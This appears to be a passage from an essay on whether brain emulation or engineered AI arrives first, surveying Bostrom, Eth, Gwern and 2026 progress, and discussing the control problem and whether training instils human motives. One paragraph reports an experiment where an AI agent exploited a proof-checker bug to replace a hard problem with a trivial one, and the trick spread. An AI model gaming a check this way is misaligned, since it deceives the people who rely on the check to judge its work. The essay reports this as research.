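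A push for emulation also has to change which technology arrives first, and according to note 28, it can do so only if the two dates are close, with AI slightly ahead. Suppose AI is due in 2050 and a push can bring emulation forward by five years. If emulation was due in 2052, it now comes first. If it was due in 2100, it still comes too late, and the main effect of the push may be to hasten neuromorphic AI. If it was due in 2040, it would have come first anyway and now arrives in 2035, with less hardware overhang but also less time to prepare.

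Bostrom was confident in 2014 that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, because so many laborious steps remained. A push would therefore matter mainly if machine intelligence of every kind came fairly late. He concludes that promoting emulation is most attractive to someone who

- is very pessimistic about humans solving the control problem for AI;
- is not too worried about neuromorphic AI, multipolar outcomes or a second transition;
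- thinks that emulation and AI would arrive at about the same time without a push;
- wants superintelligence to come neither very late nor very early.

The first three conditions correspond to quantities in the sums above. Pessimism about humans means a high *q*. The second condition requires, among other things, a high *s* and a low *p*₂, and the third means the push could change the order. The fourth is presumably included because someone who wants superintelligence very late has no reason to hurry emulation, and someone who wants it very early can't get it this way. A person could easily hold one or two of these views, but few people are likely to hold all four with any confidence.

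### Eth's case for emulation despite a second transition

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Daniel Eth, then an applied physicist at Yale, weighed the same considerations and favoured emulation. He agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI is the most dangerous of the three and that de novo AI would eventually overtake emulations. He disagrees mainly about how large the two risks are.

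He expects the emulation transition to be fairly safe. Brains tolerate small errors, so a slightly faulty emulation might still be a sane person, and psychologists and psychiatrists already have ways to look for antisocial tendencies. When he wrote, the world had seven billion human-level minds, and none had taken it over. Because brains are messy, an emulation should also be slow to improve, which would give people time to stop a dangerous one. The comparison with the world's population seems weak, though, because those seven billion people have different aims. Shulman was worried about a million fast copies of one person, who might all have the same aims.

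Eth expects emulations to handle the AI transition better than biological humans would. Society could choose clever and ethical people to copy. Emulations could also help teach an AI human values. If the AI learns by watching people and being corrected by them, emulations that think a thousand times faster could give it far more feedback in the same period. Eth also cites the prediction in Hanson's *The Age of Em* that most emulations would be more patient, less prone to mistakes and better at coordinating than people are now. He admits that in the economy Hanson describes, the market would select emulations for profit instead of virtue, and that firms in a tight race might regard safeguards as dispensable.

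Eth argues that if such a team couldn't make a safe de novo AI, biological humans would be even less likely to. That is probably right, but it shows only that *p*₂ is lower than *q*, and the table includes cases where a lower *p*₂ isn't enough. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first transition being as safe as he thinks.

Eth reads Bostrom as ambivalent at first and later leaning towards de novo AI first. There is some basis for this, since Bostrom recommends emulation first only to pessimists. But Bostrom calls the comparison between the two routes "very unclear", and he presents neuromorphic by-products, a separate problem, as the most significant further reason not to push for emulation.

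Eth compares the three kinds of machine by plotting expected safety against similarity to the human brain, which gives a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first, because a more brain-like machine is messier and harder to give any particular set of values. It rises steeply near the right-hand end, where the machine is close enough to a human brain to have human values already. Neuromorphic AI is at the bottom of the J. Eth based the curve on his argument, not on measurements, and Bostrom could accept its general shape while doubting that the right-hand end is higher than the left.

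The shape explains why Eth cares so much about the order in which technologies mature. He wants researchers to develop nanoscale neural probes, which could record what happens inside and between the cells of a living brain. Electron microscopes show structure but destroy the tissue, MRI is too coarse, and electrodes that record single cells can't cover large circuits. Eth thinks emulation probably needs the information these tools miss, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and involves some 200 less common signalling chemicals as well as about ten common ones. Neuromorphic AI could more easily do without it, since its designers can invent a substitute for anything they don't understand. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought automated microscopes and laboratory experiments on neurons might be enough, in which case the probes would matter less.

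Better probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake de novo AI, as Eth acknowledges. He replies that the two brain-based technologies will probably arrive close together, with a larger gap between them and de novo AI, so the probes are more likely to change which brain-based technology comes first. In an invented example, probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by six. If neuromorphic AI was due in 40 years, emulation in 42 and de novo AI in 60, emulation would now come first. But if de novo AI was due in 38 years, neuromorphic AI in 40 and emulation in 45, neuromorphic AI would come first. Eth's advice could therefore backfire if the gaps differ from those he expects.

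### Machine learning from brain data

The essayist Gwern doubts that anyone would get through decades of brain research without using the results to build AI. In *WBE and DRL*, an essay begun in 2018, Gwern describes "brain imitation learning", in which recordings of brain activity are used to train artificial neural networks. Researchers might show the same pictures to many people, record their brain activity, and train a network to both reproduce that activity and name what is in the pictures. The aim would be to learn whatever method human brains have in common, without copying any one of them. Gwern thinks this could plausibly lead to human-level AI long before emulation, which requires scanning an entire brain and finding enough computing power to run it.

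In a later forum comment, Gwern asked what people who expect emulation first think everyone will do with such expensive scanning data in the meantime. Scanning would presumably advance from pieces the size of an insect's brain to whole monkey brains and then to a human one. At every stage, AI researchers could train on the available scans, and the resulting machines would have none of the safety that people hope for from an emulation.

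This is a serious problem for Eth's proposal, because probes that record living brains in fine detail would supply the kind of data Gwern has in mind. It also casts some doubt on Bostrom's preference for scanning. Evolution fitted the brain's wiring to the behaviour of biological neurons, so the wiring alone may be of little use to a network whose units behave quite differently. But a network can learn to imitate recorded activity without having the same wiring or kind of units.

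The early experiments were less impressive than the idea. Gwern conceded that researchers could usually do better with a simpler method and a larger amount of ordinary data. Brain data may therefore do little to speed up AI, which would make the coupling less dangerous. But if AI can reach human level without brain data, emulation will probably not come first.

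## What happened to the debate once engineered AI came first

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups of researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that the groups gave much the same answers except on emulation. Nobody in the group drawn from the 100 most-cited AI authors picked it, while 46% of the group from AGI conferences did. Respondents could pick several approaches from a list, so that 46% didn't necessarily expect emulation to come first. But the small community that worked on AGI clearly took emulation more seriously than the best-known researchers in the wider field did.

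So far the best-known researchers look right, though not because emulation has fallen behind schedule. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* cites Sandberg's median forecast of 2064 for the technology. Max Schons, who led a 2025 report on the state of the field, suggests the late 2040s for a first human emulation in his essay for Asimov Press. He puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars and adds that it could easily take another 20 to 50 years.

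The surprising progress came in AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions several recent results by AI systems, including a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. The paper, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, still doesn't consider today's models general enough to count as AGI, which it defines as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. But nobody has a human emulation of any quality to compare with these models.

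Hanson had expected emulation to come first because he thought intelligent software would be very hard to write. He may have been right about the difficulty, but developers mostly avoided writing such software by hand. Instead, they built large networks and used a training procedure to find the settings.

### Mapped brains and simulated brains

The table shows how far emulation has come. It draws on Schons's essay and on *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on whether emulation could still affect AI safety.

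| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete for ten worms | Basic crawling, but no learning |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for two flies | Responses in feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | At least 70,000 | One fish scanned, tracing unfinished in early 2026 | Basic models of the whole brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Pieces of up to a cubic millimetre | About 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
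| Human | About 86 billion | Pieces of about a cubic millimetre | Every neuron, with guessed wiring |

The fly is the best case of brain emulation. In 2024, a group at Berkeley built a model from the fly's wiring, fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, and let the activity spread. The firing rates and rhythms matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. However, the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and their model doesn't fly, court or learn.

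The human simulation is much less impressive than its neuron count suggests. A team at Fudan University ran it on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, though MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron a tenth to a fifth of the connections a real neuron has.

Even the emulation of the worm remains unfinished, although the worm's wiring has been public since 1986. Schons attributes this to a shortage of data about what the neurons do. Nobody has recorded more than about half of a worm's neurons at once, partly because its head swings too fast for the tracking software. Computing power is a smaller obstacle at this scale, since a single chip from the 1980s could have run a simple model of all 300 neurons.

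Learning is the largest gap. Most of these models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they can at best behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. To find out how connections change, researchers would need to follow the same ones for hours or days in an intact brain, but the microscopes that show enough detail destroy the tissue.

Mistakes in copying the brain's learning rules might also matter more than mistakes elsewhere. Eth had hoped that a slightly faulty emulation would still be a sane person, because brains tolerate small errors. The memo's author agrees about the signals that neurons exchange from moment to moment, since people who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and talk. But the learning rules seem more delicate. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all affect them, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might change over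 time like someone on a strong drug. This makes human motives harder to copy than the early advocates assumed, because motives depend on how a person responds to experience as well as on their current wiring.

The same author estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost roughly $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. The speed is limited because the model has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, each step would have to take ten millionths of a second, slightly less than the chips need for the calculations alone. At 100 times human speed, each step would have to take a millionth of a second, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return.

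At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would amount to 20 subjective years instead of 4,000. Better hardware might raise the limit, and a simplified copy of the emulation might run much faster, though it would be harder to know whether the copy still had the person's values. But a project that had to wait for either would lose some of its lead.

AI has meanwhile become one of the main tools for mapping brains. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect it to drive much of the field's further progress. A Google Research program that traces neurons through stacks of images has already cut the human labour of checking the results about eightyfold. Bostrom worried that emulation research would speed up AI, but so far AI seems to have helped emulation research more than the reverse.

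AI probably can't speed up emulation enough for it to arrive when people wanted its help. According to the memo, even if AGI arrived tomorrow and took over the research, a human emulation would need at least six months and more likely over a year. Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. The project would then have to test the whole process on at least one mouse before it destroyed a human brain.

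### Where language models fit

Large language models are de novo AI by the 2012 definition, because nobody copied their software from a brain. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without a bird's feathers or muscles. But "invented anew" doesn't describe them well. People invented the network design and the training method, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine the network's output, largely by making it predict human writing. Language models therefore draw heavily on human minds, in a way that the division between emulation and de novo AI left out. Muehlhauser and Salamon's discarded category of "opaque AI", whose creators don't understand it in detail, fits them much better.

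In Bostrom's scheme, today's AI systems are synthetic unless every artificial neural network counts as neuromorphic. He preferred synthetic AI partly because a team that builds from first principles has to understand what it builds. Genewein and colleagues lend this some support by calling access to the full code perhaps the most distinctive feature of AI. Developers can read every number in a model, pause it, copy it and run it again on the same input, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

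But someone can read the numbers without knowing what they do. The same authors say it is unclear how greater scale produces new abilities, and whether apparent jumps in ability are real or come from the way researchers measure them. They describe extracting interpretable features from models as work that aims to make the internals visible, but they don't say it has succeeded. A team that has to test its own product to find out what it can do doesn't have the understanding Bostrom was counting on.

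In his exam analogy, the makers of language models are closer to the pupil who copies, except that they copy from human writing instead of the brain. Much of his main worry about neuromorphic AI therefore seems to apply to language models too. Language models are still easier to study than a half-understood copy of the cortex on less accessible hardware would be, but a neuromorphic program on an ordinary computer would be just as easy to inspect.

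Training on human writing does not necessarily give a model human motives. If it did, researchers could get the main advantage of an emulation without building one. A model presumably has to represent jealousy in some way to predict the next line of a jealous husband's letter, but a novelist can do this without being jealous. The memo argues that researchers hardly need an emulation to study human values, because language models already contain a rich model of them. That argument concerns what the models know, while Bostrom's test for an emulation requires the machine to have the tendencies itself.

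Written records also leave out much of what influenced people's decisions. Genewein and colleagues note that data about other people's decisions may not contain enough causal information for a model to learn how to make such decisions. For example, a doctor's notes may record a prescription but not the look on the patient's face that prompted it. A model could learn to write the same prescriptions for different reasons, and its choices would differ from the doctor's only in unusual cases.

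In the comments on *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a speculative forum post, its author argues that language models start out somewhat human-like because they model human thinking, but that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming then moves them away from it, and nobody knows what goals they end up with. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne raise a different concern, that training on people's approval or disapproval changes outward behaviour but seems to leave a model's internal drives untouched. These arguments imply that training may change a model's goals too much or too little, and neither gives much reason to expect the model to end up with human motives.

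Behaviour alone is unlikely to settle the matter. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers, and then staged a boycott. People act in much the same way, but the agents could have learned both roles from human writing, which is full of cheats and whistleblowers, without caring about honesty in mathematics.

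### Disputes over emulation research since 2023

*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) says that people worried about AI had traditionally regarded emulation before AGI as "desirable but unrealistic". Rapid progress in AI has made it look even less realistic, but some people took that progress as a reason to try harder.

*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao 2024) reports on a meeting of about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders in Berkeley in May 2024. According to the foreword, forecasts of earlier AGI had led people to ask whether they could greatly speed up emulation, so that human-aligned software would exist in time to reduce the danger from other AI. Some projects aimed for detailed copies and others were "lo-fi", including one that sought to model an animal's behaviour precisely enough to put the copy through a kind of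 Turing test.

Short AGI forecasts make emulating brains first more urgent but less achievable. AGI is perhaps years away and emulation probably decades away, so the gap is too wide to meet Bostrom's condition for a useful push toward emulation, unless something delays AI. Low-fidelity emulations could arrive sooner, but they are the least likely to preserve a person's motives.

*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* accepts this. It proposes skipping the scan and simulating how a brain grows, starting with models of proteins and using these to build models of cell parts, then cells, and finally a developing nervous system. At each level, an AI model that needs less compute would learn to reproduce the detailed simulation. The paper expects this to succeed only if work on superintelligence is "paused for a long time", or if a human-level AI can finish the project during a shorter pause.

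The memo's author has tried to work out how much preparation for such a pause would be worth. Suppose that a worldwide ban on more advanced AI has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and that emulation takes *T* months to develop. Earlier research that saves Δ months makes a difference only if the ban collapses during those Δ months. The probability of this is roughly

*h*Δ × exp(−*hT*),

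which is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(e*T*). The author guesses that spending $100 million before AGI would save about 0.3 months out of 12, which gives at most 0.9%. If the ban is very stable, emulation arrives in time anyway, and if it is very fragile, emulation arrives too late in either case. The author then assumes only a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that governments would agree on such a ban, and concludes that the money is probably better spent elsewhere. Several of these inputs are little more than guesses, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor to make a big investment look attractive.

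The recent forum post that calls emulation research net harmful argues that a project must produce many partial emulations before a whole one, and that AI developers could train and scale up any part that worked. The harm would therefore grow until the project was nearly complete, and the benefit would come only with the last few per cent of progress. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data would increase the harm, because it is easier to find something that works than to find what a human brain does. The post builds on Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI and Gwern's about brain data, and adds a reason why even a determined project might produce something less human than intended.

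One reply accepts most of this but defends connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring. Its author thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that neuroscientists have already studied it in so much detail that a complete map would add little to AI. Human drives such as compassion, in this view, depend on a few thousand small and very different groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. At the current rate of about ten groups a year, characterising them all would take centuries, but a wiring map could show which to study first. Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to policymakers. They complain that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and say these structures might suggest better ways to train AI.

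The original poster doubts that this would solve the control problem, and would give up even a small chance of solving it to avoid bringing AGI closer. The disagreement is partly about timing. The critic thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, so hastening it could lose a lot of time. The defender thinks AGI will probably come sooner, but hopes for a basic map of the human brain by 2040 or 2050 in case it doesn't. On these assumptions, connectomics looks like a sensible long shot if it reveals more about drives than about learning. Larger maps of animal brains should help to test whether it does.

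### Why the term faded

The term "de novo AI" was useful while brain emulation was a serious competitor, much as "horseless carriage" was useful while people still expected carriages to have horses. Once nearly all work on AGI was de novo, writers could say "AI" or "AGI" and expect readers to know which kind they meant. Nobody seems to have counted how often the term appears, so the judgement that it declined rests on examples.

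*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) has sections on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini under the heading "Critical Pathways". Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes from AGI to superintelligence, none of which is emulation: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI. Elsewhere in their paper, they list uploading human brains with curing ageing and building Dyson spheres as things that even a superintelligence might not be able to do. They also list the advantages of digital minds, such as perfect copies, backups and faster thought. Salamon and Shulman had discussed the same advantages in emulations, but Genewein and colleagues can attribute them to AI without saying which kind they mean.

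The phrase "de novo AI" has also become more ambiguous. Biochemists use "de novo" for proteins and drug molecules they design from scratch, often with AI, so a reader who sees the two terms together today may well think of chemistry.

The term "de novo AI" survives mainly where people still compare AI with emulation, but even there they don't always use it. AISafety.info asks whether emulation will arrive before "other forms of AGI", which treats emulation as one form of AGI and doesn't name the others. The 2026 memo uses "de novo AI" in several places and "synthetic AI" and "purpose-built AI" in others, apparently for the same thing.
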